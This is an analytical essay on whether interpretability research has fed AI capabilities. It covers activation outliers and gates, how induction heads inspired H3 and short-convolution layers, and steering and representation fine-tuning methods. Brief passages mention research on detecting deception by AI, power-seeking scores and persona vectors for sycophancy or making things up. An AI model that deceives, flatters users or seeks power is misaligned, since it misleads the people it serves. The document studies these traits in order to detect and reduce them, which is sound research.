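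The tests also show that engineers can't judge the risk of a spike directly from the size of the largest activation, at least when they compare different optimizers. In the ungated models, outliers grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate, while spikes increased much faster. At twice the best learning rate, models trained with Muon had larger activations and larger typical gradient norms than those trained with AdamW, yet spiked far less often.

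Full-scale training of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had no loss spikes, and the team didn't need QK-Clip. Kimi K2, which used QK-Clip, also trained without spikes, so gates are evidently not the only way to keep a large run stable. But the Gated Residual also improves performance, whereas QK-Clip is only meant to stabilize training without hurting performance.

### Rival explanations of massive activations

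Other researchers think that massive activations, the enormous values at a few tokens, serve training more than the computation itself. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, start from how learning signals travel backwards through attention. If token *t* gives token *s* an attention weight of *a*ₜₛ, then *s* receives that share of the gradient *g*ₜ from *t*. The gradient at the value vector of *s* is therefore the sum

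Σₜ aₜₛ gₜ

over all tokens from *s* onwards. An attention sink gets a large share from nearly every later token, so gradients pile up there. In the models tested, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the other early tokens. But when a normalization layer divides by the size of a vector, it also divides the gradient that passes back through it. Making the vector ten times larger makes the returning gradient roughly ten times smaller. On this view, massive activations protect earlier layers from a flood of gradients.

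Chen and colleagues tested this by weakening the gradients on the path through the values. Massive activations shrank while attention sinks remained, and the same happened in a control that changed only the backward pass. The control did not change the computation the model performs as it processes text, so this result is hard to explain if the model needs massive activations to rescale other values during that computation.

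In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) attribute the size of massive activations to weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. When they switched weight decay off near the activations' peak in a model with 51 million parameters, typical activations kept growing. When they left it on, typical activations fell by 11%, even at a constant learning rate. The massive activation's peak size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay setting, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak.

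McClendon and colleagues also qualify the gradient explanation. They found that the gradient depends on the vector's overall size, and that removing the largest value changed the RMS by only about 5%. But their small models had many fairly large values at the sink token, while fully trained larger models have a few that are far larger than the rest, so this result may not carry over to larger models.

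These explanations are partly compatible. Gradients could explain why large values are useful at the first token, and weight decay could explain where their growth stops. Rescaling could explain the smaller outliers that appear at nearly every token, which are the focus of the GatedNorm research. The stress tests don't resolve the question, because a gate rescales both the forward signal and the gradient that passes back through it. Developers can use the gate without knowing which effect matters more.

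### Whether understanding led to the gate

In 2023, Yelysei Bondarenko's team at Qualcomm traced outliers to attention heads that learn to do nothing, then proposed a gate as a cleaner way for heads to do this. They tested it on smaller models to make quantization easier. Qwen's 2025 study cites this as the work closest to its own, but the Qwen team found the best position for its gate by comparing options and explained the result afterwards.

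GatedNorm is stronger evidence that understanding helped. The team argued that outliers served to control the scale of activations, inferred that an explicit control should replace them, and built one that worked. The explanation of the attention gate had helped produce the next design within about a year. The Gated Residual is a less clear case, because trial and error might have led to it anyway. According to the Qwen team, experiments on how layers should read the four branches led to an elementwise gate, which turned out to be GatedNorm applied to a wider stream.

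Measurements inside the model also showed that two of the four branches usually dominated, so the team tried letting each layer read only those two to reduce memory traffic. Loss and benchmark scores hardly changed in pretraining, but the model was clearly worse after post-training, and the team dropped the change.

None of this is a clear case of capability spillover, since engineers at Google, Moonshot and Alibaba were trying to train better models. The closest link to safety-minded research is a 2023 study in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic investigated why outliers settle in particular entries of the residual stream and traced this to the Adam optimizer. Two years later, Jungwoo Park and colleagues replaced Adam with an optimizer chosen to avoid that effect, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. But McClendon and colleagues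 credit a different paper, on how training settings affect quantization, as the starting point of that project, and the model is far smaller than frontier models.

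## Circuit analysis and the design of new architectures

Most of the work on gates and outliers came from engineers who were already trying to build better models. Circuit analysis is a better test of spillover, because one team of architecture designers credited research that others had done for safety. Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, hoping that reverse-engineering transformers would help people fix safety problems and anticipate new ones. Nine months after they published, Fu and colleagues designed H3, an alternative to attention, to have the same abilities as induction heads.

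### How induction heads work

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a model reads the tokens "red fox ran past red", an induction head makes "fox" more likely to come next, because "fox" followed "red" last time. This works even if the model never saw the two words together in training.

The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token. The residual stream at "fox" then contains the information that "red" came before it, as well as "fox" itself. In the later layer, the induction head at the final "red" uses this information to attend to "fox" and copies it to the output.

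A single ordinary head can't easily do this. The final "red" could attend to the first "red", but tokens in these models receive information only from earlier tokens, so the first "red" contains no information about what came after it. The model has to store at "fox" the fact that "red" came before it, and only then can the induction head use it.

Olsson and colleagues tested this account by giving every head a shortcut, which they called a smeared key. It blends each token's key with the previous token's key:

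k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here *α* is a learned number and σ turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of one half, the key at "fox" is an equal mix of its own key and the key at "red", so a single head can find "fox" directly. One-layer transformers normally don't show the sudden improvement in using earlier text that deeper models show early in training. With smeared keys, one-layer transformers also showed this improvement, and deeper models showed it sooner.

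In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the improvement in prediction that the models got from earlier text. The evidence that induction heads matter as much in large models is only correlational.

A smeared key is a very short convolution, a weighted sum over neighbouring tokens. Olsson and colleagues built it to test a theory, but architecture designers later made considerable use of nearly the same operation.

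### H3 and the recall tasks

Attention gets expensive in long texts because every token compares itself with every earlier one. A state space model avoids this by keeping a memory of fixed size, called the state, and updating it at each token:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

The input at token *i* is *uᵢ*, the state is *xᵢ*, the output is *yᵢ*, and the capital letters are learned matrices. Generating a token takes the same amount of computation however much text came before. By 2022 these models did well on audio and time series, but their perplexity on language was often several points worse than that of transformers.

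To find out what was missing, Fu and colleagues trained small two-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a marker appears somewhere in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to name the token that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, the sequence contains several pairs, and the model has to complete the pair whose first token is repeated at the end. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", for example, the right answer is 2. They cited Olsson and colleagues for the view that abilities like these account for most of what transformers learn from context.

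The table shows how two existing state space models, H3, and attention did on these tasks. It also gives the perplexity (lower is better) of 125-million-parameter models that the team trained on 50 billion tokens of web text.

| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – | – |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
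| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 | – |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models lacked two abilities: remembering what came just after a particular token, and comparing tokens with each other. H3 supplies both by combining two state space models with multiplication:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

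*Q*, *K* and *V* are projections of the input, much like the queries, keys and values in attention. The shift model moves its memory by one place at each token, turning [a, b, c] into [0, a, b], so recent tokens stay available. The diagonal model can retain information for the rest of the text.

When the model reaches the 2 in the example's pair "a 2", the shift model is still supplying the key of the previous token, a. Multiplying that key by the value of 2 stores the value in long-term memory. When a appears again at the end, multiplying the memory by *Q* retrieves the 2. A single H3 layer can therefore perform the functions of both the previous-token head and the induction head.

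The H3 hybrid with two attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.6, compared with 20.6 for the transformer. This was the most widely noticed result, but it is weaker evidence for the recall theory than the comparison without attention. Gated State Spaces did worst on both tasks, yet it reached 19.8 once it also had two attention layers. H3's special design therefore improved the hybrid by only 0.2 points, presumably because attention could already do the recalling. Without attention, H3 beat the older models by 3 to 3.9 points. Even then, the tasks predicted perplexity only roughly, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both but had lower perplexity.

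The team then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard text dataset, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a public transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. But the team compared the larger hybrids with models that other people had trained, so differences in training could explain part of the hybrids' lead.

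### From H3 to Qwen

Newer designs soon replaced H3, though they kept some of its parts. In 2023 Michael Poli and colleagues introduced Hyena, which relies on long convolutions and multiplication. The same year Simran Arora and colleagues, from the Stanford laboratory behind H3, made the recall task harder. In their version, multi-query associative recall, a model has to look up several keys in one sequence, as it would in ordinary text. The laboratory used recall tests when it designed its next architecture, Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention.

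Linear attention drops the softmax, so a model can add all the keys and values into one table of fixed size:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

The model reads this table by multiplying it by the current query. Entries with similar keys interfere with one another, and the simplest version never removes anything. Gated DeltaNet addresses both problems. It lets old entries fade. Before writing a new value, it also computes what the table already returns for that key, then adds only the difference, scaled by a write strength. If the table returns 3, the new value is 5 and the write strength is 0.5, the table will return 4 after the write.

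Mamba, by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, who also co-led H3, is a state space model whose updates depend on the current token. Mamba and Gated DeltaNet apply a short convolution, typically over four tokens, before anything enters their long-term memory. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, traces this component to H3's shift model, which is a convolution when its input matrix is fixed. If induction heads influenced Mamba, as Orgad and colleagues say, the influence is easiest to trace through this convolution.

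Alibaba adopted Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next in 2025 and kept it in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, where three of every four layers use it. The fourth used full attention at first and a sparse version later. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the short convolutions act on the queries, keys and values and provide local information before the model compresses it. In a test with 25-billion-parameter models, this hybrid averaged 53.81 on nine benchmarks, versus 49.87 for full attention. A hybrid that replaced Gated DeltaNet with attention to only the latest 128 tokens scored 51.15. The Qwen team cautions that the test can't show which component produced the gain.

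### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu isolated the convolution and added it to ordinary transformers. As in the induction circuit, recall normally takes two attention layers, one of which only passes information to the next token. Allen-Zhu argues that attention over the whole text is excessive for such a small job.

A Canon layer, named after the musical form in which voices repeat a melody at a delay, does the job directly:

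h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

Each *w* is a learned vector. The full version puts these layers before and inside both attention and the feed-forward layer. On a simple task of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed vectors with at least 128 entries, but 16 were enough with a Canon layer. Even fixed random weights helped a lot, so the benefit comes mainly from access to neighbouring tokens and much less from exactly how they are mixed.

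On small synthetic tasks, Canon layers let transformers follow chains of links two to four times as long. But in ordinary pretraining with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gains were generally smaller than the differences between random seeds, and an academic team might well have abandoned the idea at that point.

Allen-Zhu, then at Meta, went on to train 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. The code and results were public by December 2025, and the full write-up followed. The write-up, a later part of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), compares transformers with and without Canon layers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. "Tokens saved" means how much earlier in training the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final score.

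| Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU without Canon | MMLU with Canon | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 44.5 | 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 45.5 | 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 53.2 | 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 60.6 | 62.4 | 28% |

In each of the four settings, the worst Canon run also had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best ordinary run. The baselines were strong. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points higher than one NVIDIA had trained on the same data with the same budget.

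The layers add at most 0.15% to the parameter count and, with a reasonably efficient implementation, 2.1% to 3.3% to training step time. If time is a fair proxy for compute, a 28% saving with a 3% overhead gives a compute-equivalent gain of 1/(0.72 × 1.03), or about 1.35, which is large for such a small component.

The exact figure is uncertain, partly because the Canon models also applied their position encoding to only a quarter of each head's entries, so the comparison tests both changes together. MMLU scores also moved by 2 to 3 points between neighbouring checkpoints, so any single crossing point is imprecise. Allen-Zhu tested only base models, and post-training can reveal problems that pretraining doesn't. The Qwen team found that removing position encoding from its full-attention layers made little difference in pretraining, but after post-training the model failed to stop writing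 much more often. Allen-Zhu's change is milder, but only tests after post-training could show whether it is safe.

The other 48 runs tested linear attention, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2, each of which already had one short convolution. Before Allen-Zhu added the remaining Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet beat simple linear attention by up to 1.1 points on the benchmark average. With those layers, the two were within 0.3 points at every size, and their training curves were nearly identical. Much of the benefit designers attributed to more elaborate memory updates may therefore come from mixing neighbouring tokens.

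None of this work has solved the problem of recall in linear models. Allen-Zhu gave models the birth years of five people, scattered among 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for one person's birth year. The best linear model with 8 billion parameters answered correctly 68.2% of the time, while transformers of that size scored above 97%. This gap may be why developers who use Gated DeltaNet still keep some attention layers.

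### Whether the gain persisted with scale

In 2023, AI safety researchers argued online about whether H3 was the first real case of interpretability speeding up capabilities. One replied that designers had credited interpretability before. But this researcher knew of no real advance that had followed, and certainly none that persisted with scale. In the researcher's view, extra structure that people build into neural networks almost always stops helping as models grow, with a few exceptions such as attention and residual connections.

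That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2023, and H3 as a complete layer still supports it, but the claim no longer holds for the short convolution. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (125 billion parameters) includes one, and Canon's saving showed no sign of shrinking between 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu also reports that two larger open models, Inkling (975 billion) and Marin (535 billion), have since added short convolutions. Both apply them to the keys, which is very close to Olsson's smeared keys. Developers of models that size presumably had some evidence that the change was worthwhile, but its use in two models doesn't show how much it helped or that the developers got the idea from Canon layers.

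Part of the same 2023 argument still applies. Because so few ideas survive scaling, most cases are weak evidence about the danger of publishing, but a single idea that does survive could matter a great deal. The short convolution seems to be one that survived, though it is harder to determine how much of the credit belongs to interpretability.

### How much the designers needed the circuit

In September 2021, before the two papers on induction heads appeared, David So and colleagues at Google published Primer, a transformer that an automated search had improved. One of the changes the search found was a short convolution on the queries, keys and values. This timing counts against crediting the induction-head circuit with the invention. It also bears on Olah's 2019 question of whether people who understand their models can design better ones than automated search can, since here the search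 found the change first.

Yet Primer's convolution did not become a standard part of transformers, and Allen-Zhu learned of Primer only after releasing the first version of the Canon paper. A component found by search, with no explanation of why it works, is easy to overlook or dismiss as a quirk of one setup. The recall theory gave designers a reason to expect the component to help, especially in models without attention. So research on the circuit may have done more to spread the idea than to produce it.

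The test task, associative recall, is also older than the circuit. Researchers used it to study recurrent networks between 2014 and 2016, and Fu and colleagues cite one of those studies as its source, so they didn't need to analyze a transformer's internals to find it. Olsson and colleagues gave them evidence that this toy problem mattered for real language models, which may have reduced their doubt about where to look. In describing where Canon layers came from, Allen-Zhu mentions conversations at a workshop and earlier work on averaging nearby tokens.

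The designers trained small models on artificial data, saw which ones failed, and changed the architecture, rather than working from circuits found in large models. Allen-Zhu considers associative recall too shallow a test and prefers tasks that need several steps of reasoning. This method is closer to measuring behaviour under controlled conditions than to reverse engineering. Its great advantage is that one run on the synthetic tasks costs 100 to 1,000 times less than one of the large pretraining runs.

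Interpretability has been better at explaining afterwards why the designs work. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Aryaman Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models to recall one of 32 key-value pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. They then corrupted the key in a pair, which ruined the answer, and restored the original activations at one position at a time. If restoring them at the value's position repaired the answer, the model must have stored the link between key and value there, as an induction circuit does.

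The largest models in the comparison gave the right answer these average probabilities:

| Architecture | Probability of the right answer | Where the model makes the link |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | At the value, by induction |
| Based | 98.5% | At the value, by induction |
| Mamba | 90.3% | Within one layer, through its short convolution |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | Within one layer |
| Hyena | 29.9% | Within one layer |
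| H3 | 1.0% | Fails to learn the task |

H3, which Fu and colleagues had designed for recall, failed completely when the recall task had more pairs and a larger vocabulary. Its perfect score in 2022 was on very short sequences with few symbols. This weakens the argument that H3 predicted language better than older models because it had mastered recall.

Arora and colleagues also varied the width of Mamba's convolution. Mamba could learn the task with a width of two tokens but not with a width of one, which gives no access to neighbours. This is strong evidence for the recall theory, because the ablation changes exactly the property that matters under the theory. Replacing the short convolution in Based with a long one also ruined its performance, and Hyena did badly despite having a short convolution, so a convolution isn't enough by itself. On a second task, where a key and its value need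 not be neighbours, Mamba learned a two-layer induction mechanism when it had no convolution.

These experiments explain designs that already existed, and it isn't clear that anyone has used them to build a better architecture. More recent work on recall has led to a change in training instead. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) compared models with about 340 million parameters. Linear models predicted most tokens about as well as transformers did, but their loss was 0.12 to 0.22 higher when a rare pair of tokens came up again. Such pairs made up only 1.7% of the text.

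The models' fixed-size memory had room for these associations, but the models had not learned to use it, perhaps because ordinary text so rarely rewards recall. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single layer directly on recall, with a memory the size of one layer's in their language models, it retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. They then changed the last 20% of the language models' training by repeating sentences within the text and giving extra weight to predictions that benefit from distant context. Together, the two changes closed the gap with a normally trained transformer on distant pairs, but slightly worsened general language modelling. A task designed to test new architectures has therefore led to a way of improving existing ones by changing only the last part of training, at least in small models.

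Without the papers on induction heads, designers of new architectures would probably still have used recall tasks and short convolutions, because both already existed, but they might have taken longer to see that the two should be used together. The delay is hard to estimate, but a year or so seems more plausible than a decade, because many groups were looking for replacements for attention that needed less compute.

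### A decomposition that came after the design

The Qwen team went further than most developers in analysing its own architecture. It had already chosen the Gated Residual, its four-branch residual stream, by comparing loss and benchmark scores. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* then examines what the extra branches do. Each branch accumulates the outputs that layers write to it, so the team could split the input to any part of a layer exactly into contributions from all the earlier parts. Elhage and colleagues had used the same property of the residual stream to decompose small transformers.

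The team compared a 20-layer model that used the Gated Residual with an otherwise identical model without it. One of the Gated Residual's four branches carried information across many layers, while the other three mostly linked nearby layers. The first layer's Gated DeltaNet output supplied 13.8% of the input to an attention block 15 layers later, compared with 2.0% in the model without the Gated Residual. All five of the trained models that the team checked had exactly one long-distance branch.

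This circuit-style analysis is good and makes the design much easier to understand, but the team reports no changes to the model resulting from it. The analysis was possible largely because the team had earlier dropped a step that mixed the branches. They dropped it because it added memory traffic without a significant gain.

The team's shortcut of reading only two of the four branches failed after post-training, even when the team varied the number of branches from layer to layer. The decomposition suggests an explanation that the team doesn't propose. A branch that most layers hardly use may still preserve early information that a few attention layers need, so its typical use can be a poor guide to whether the model can do without it.

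Knowing the range of values in the same branches was more useful to the team than knowing where the information went. The gates keep these values within a narrow range, so the team could store them in 8 bits instead of 16. This halved the memory traffic for the residual stream with almost no loss of quality.

### Circuits in large production models

Researchers first found induction heads in transformers with only two layers and no feed-forward parts. They have since traced circuits in far larger models. In 2025, for example, an Anthropic team studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and found that it chose a rhyming word before writing the line that would end with it.

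There is no well-documented case of circuit tracing in a model like this leading to a better architecture or cheaper pretraining. Companies may have unpublished examples, but there are good reasons to expect few. A traced circuit usually explains how one model handles one kind of prompt, while a designer needs something that holds for every model and nearly every text. Induction heads were unusual because the circuit was simple, appeared in models of every size with at least two layers, and depended on a limitation that a designer could remove with a few lines of code. A circuit for choosing rhymes doesn't suggest a similar change to the architecture, and developers who want better rhymes can train on more poetry instead.

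Detailed circuits are more likely to help researchers repair a particular model, for example by finding the cause of a specific error. Small models have so far been much more useful for designing new architectures, partly because researchers can change one and check whether their explanation holds in a matter of minutes.

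## Steering and fine-tuning internal representations

Findings about a model's internal representations can be applied unusually quickly, often without any training. Once a direction in a model's activations has been found, anyone who can run the model can add the direction to its activations and see what changes. A circuit for choosing rhymes is much harder to use, and gives developers little to build into their next model.

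### Reading and writing

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) divides this research into reading, which measures a concept in a model's activations, and control, which changes the activations.

The simplest method uses one vector for both. A researcher runs the model on prompts that show a property and on prompts that don't, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

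w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

To read the property in a new activation *h*, the researcher takes the dot product of *h* and *w*. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of *w* at that layer and lets the computation continue:

h′ = h + αw

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two honest prompts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two dishonest prompts give (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, (3, 1). A new prompt gives (2, 2), whose dot product with the vector is 8. The dot product is 14 for the honest average and 4 for the dishonest average, so the new activation is slightly closer to the dishonest side. Steering with α = 0.5 adds half the vector, which moves the activation to (3.5, 2.5) and raises the dot product to 13. Steering with α = 4 moves it to (14, 6), far from the activations of any of the prompts,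 and a real model pushed that far tends to write nonsense.

A direction that accurately detects a concept in a model's activations can be useless for steering the model. Zou and colleagues tested several ways of finding a direction for how desirable a situation is. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, detected desirability most accurately, but adding its direction to the activations hardly changed the model's behaviour. This can happen because a probe can use any signal that accompanies a concept, including signals that the rest of the model does not use.

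### Three methods from 2023

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) wanted to make models more truthful. They trained a probe on every attention head of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best probe distinguished true answers from false ones 83.3% of the time, although the model itself usually failed to give good answers. They described this as a gap between what the model "knows" and what it "tells". The size of the gap is hard to interpret, since guessing would be right 50% of the time.

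To narrow the gap, they chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each head's output towards its average for true answers, by 15 standard deviations. The shift is the same for every token, so developers can build it into the model's weights and add almost no computation when the model runs. The table gives a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness, so a model scores lower if it avoids errors by refusing to comment.

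| Model | Without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 43.5% |
| LLaMA-7B with example answers in the prompt | 49.5% | 51.4% |
| Alpaca (LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions) | 32.5% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna (another fine-tuned version) | 51.5% | 74.0% |

The result for Alpaca is impressive, but putting a few examples in the prompt helped LLaMA-7B more than the intervention did, and adding the intervention to those examples gained only 1.9 points more. The intervention also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its perplexity by about 38%. It was intended to make models truthful, but it also raised LLaMA-7B's score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, from 35.7% to 40.2% with no further tuning.

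*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) builds a steering vector from only two prompts. Its method, activation addition, subtracts the activations for a prompt such as "Hate" from those for "Love" and adds the scaled difference to the residual stream. With a vector for weddings, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's outputs mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. A different vector reduced the toxicity score of OPT, an older Meta model, from 0.134 to 0.112, but made its text less fluent. In Llama 3, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108.

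Several members of this team worked at AI safety organizations, but the paper's stated aim was to bring out more of what models can do. It proposed that models have an "elicitation overhang", meaning abilities that nobody yet knows how to elicit, and that steering might elicit some that prompting can't.

Zou and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, aimed more explicitly at safety and wanted to detect and prevent deception by advanced AI. Their most effective method runs each input with two instructions, one to be truthful and one to be untruthful, and steers the model with the difference between the resulting internal representations. This raised the multiple-choice accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on TruthfulQA from 35.9% to 54.0%, but took more than three times as much computation. Training small changes to the weights to imitate the effect gave 47.5% with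 almost no extra computation when the model runs. In text-based games, a similar method lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's power-seeking score from 106.2 to 100.0 while its game reward stayed almost the same.

The paper also includes a checklist on safety and capabilities that follows Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposal. According to the checklist, the method doesn't improve general capabilities "in any broad way", because it only nudges a fixed model. That is probably right, but TruthfulQA is a poor test of the claim. The *Safetywashing* study later found that TruthfulQA scores closely track general capability, and whatever the researchers intended, a product that gives users more correct answers is more capable.

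### From an experiment to a fine-tuning method

A steering vector pushes every activation in the same direction. Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, instead learns how to edit each activation for a particular task. *ReFT* (2024) derives its main version, LoReFT, from an interpretability experiment called an interchange intervention. In that experiment, researchers replace part of the activation *h* from one input with the same part of the activation *s* from another, to test what that part represents:

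h′ = h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

The matrix *R* has *r* rows and selects the part to replace. *Rh* is its current value, *Rs* is the new value, and *Rᵀ* writes the difference back. LoReFT keeps this formula but computes the new value from *h* itself:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Training adjusts *R*, *W* and *b* but not the model's own weights. If *h* is (2, 2), *R* selects its first entry, and *Wh* + *b* equals 5, the result is (5, 2).

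LoRA, the usual lightweight alternative to full fine-tuning, freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A LoReFT edit with *r* = 8 in a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries has 2 × 8 × 4,096 + 8 = 65,544 trainable parameters. One edit in each of 32 layers brings the total to about 2.1 million, or 0.031% of a 7-billion-parameter model. The LoRA version in the comparison trained 0.826%, about 27 times as many, because it changed several matrices in every layer and used a higher rank. Across the paper's experiments, LoReFT used 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA.

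| Test | Model | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | LLaMA 7B | 74.7% | 80.2% |
| Commonsense questions | Llama 3 8B | 80.8% | 86.6% |
| Arithmetic problems | LLaMA 7B | 46.9% | 42.6% |
| Arithmetic problems | LLaMA 13B | 51.1% | 49.6% |
| Following instructions (win rate against an older OpenAI model) | Llama 2 7B | 81.5% | 85.6% |

LoReFT did worse on arithmetic, perhaps because it edits the representations of only a few prompt tokens and the effect fades as the model writes out its working. The LoRA scores come from earlier papers, so differences in tuning may explain some of the gaps.

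Training 27 times fewer parameters doesn't take 27 times less compute, because training still has to run the whole model. The main benefit is smaller files, which matters to a company that stores thousands of customized versions of a model. Developers can merge LoRA's changes into the weights and run the model at its original speed, while LoReFT adds a small, fixed amount of computation to each prompt.

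Still, few interpretability findings have led so directly to a training method. The interchange experiments were meant to explain models, and changing one term in their formula produced ReFT, a competitor to LoRA. ReFT is therefore a case of capability spillover from interpretability, though not clearly from safety research. The ReFT paper says that interpretability "often struggles to contribute directly to improving models" and presents the method as one way to overcome this. *HEFT* (2025) mentions later versions for training across many separate devices and for combining several skills, but neither is evidence that a major developer has adopted the method.

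### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The team included Christopher Potts, who has defended the practical value of interpretability, so it had no obvious reason to make steering look bad.

For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the model had to work the concept into its answers to ordinary requests. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept's presence, relevance to the request, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The team also tested how well each method detected concepts in text. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

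| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (smaller model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one learned direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to break activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features did poorly at both detection and steering, although many researchers had hoped they would be good controls for a model's behaviour. The probe was nearly the best method for detection but the worst for steering, which is consistent with the experiments of Zou and colleagues.

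Model size matters even more for spillover. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1 fell from about 0.57 to 0.52. Larger models follow written instructions better, so prompting becomes a stronger alternative to steering as models grow. Two sizes from one family are weak evidence for a trend, but they don't suggest that the advantage of steering grows with scale.

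Sparse autoencoders have done better in later tests. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that using labelled examples to choose and label the features brought the method close to LoRA's score on AxBench. Bad labels were therefore partly responsible for the poor result in 2025, as Wu and colleagues had suspected. But matching LoRA would still leave the method well behind prompting in the original comparison.

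Other studies suggest that steering vectors are less precise than the simple arithmetic implies. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed vectors from the same data using different prompt styles. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the effect of a vector for a personality trait depends on what training has already made normal for the model, and concluded that people shouldn't think of these vectors as sliders.

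### New abilities or old ones

A fixed steering vector can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so if adding one to a model's activations makes the model more accurate, the model must already have contained most of the relevant information without using it well.

Studies of pretraining also indicate that persona vectors can only amplify traits the model can already show. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tried to extract a vector for an "evil" persona at successive stages in the training of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After 4.2 billion tokens, the model's answers were incoherent. After 8.4 billion, they were coherent, but the model couldn't yet play the persona on request, so there was no vector to extract.

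Learned edits are harder to classify. LoReFT trained Llama 2 7B to follow instructions with 1,000 examples in 18 minutes on one GPU, and its win rate of 81.9% was higher than the 71.4% of Meta's chat version. That is too little training to teach a model to write, so most of the skill came from pretraining. But *ReFT* also raises the possibility that an edit creates new paths for information inside the model, which would do more than redirect existing abilities. The weak arithmetic results suggest limits to what such paths can add.

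Drawing out a hidden ability counts as a capability improvement, and so does steering a reasoning model to check its work, because users care less about whether an ability is new than whether the product has it. But developers have other ways to draw out the same abilities, which limits the spillover from steering research to capabilities. If a good prompt or an hour of LoRA training works as well, steering adds little.

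### Using internal features during training

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used internal representations to influence what a model learns. Much of this work tries to prevent bad side effects of fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced an automated way to find directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. The method generates contrasting prompts from a description of the trait, then computes the direction as the difference between the average activations for the two sides of the contrast.

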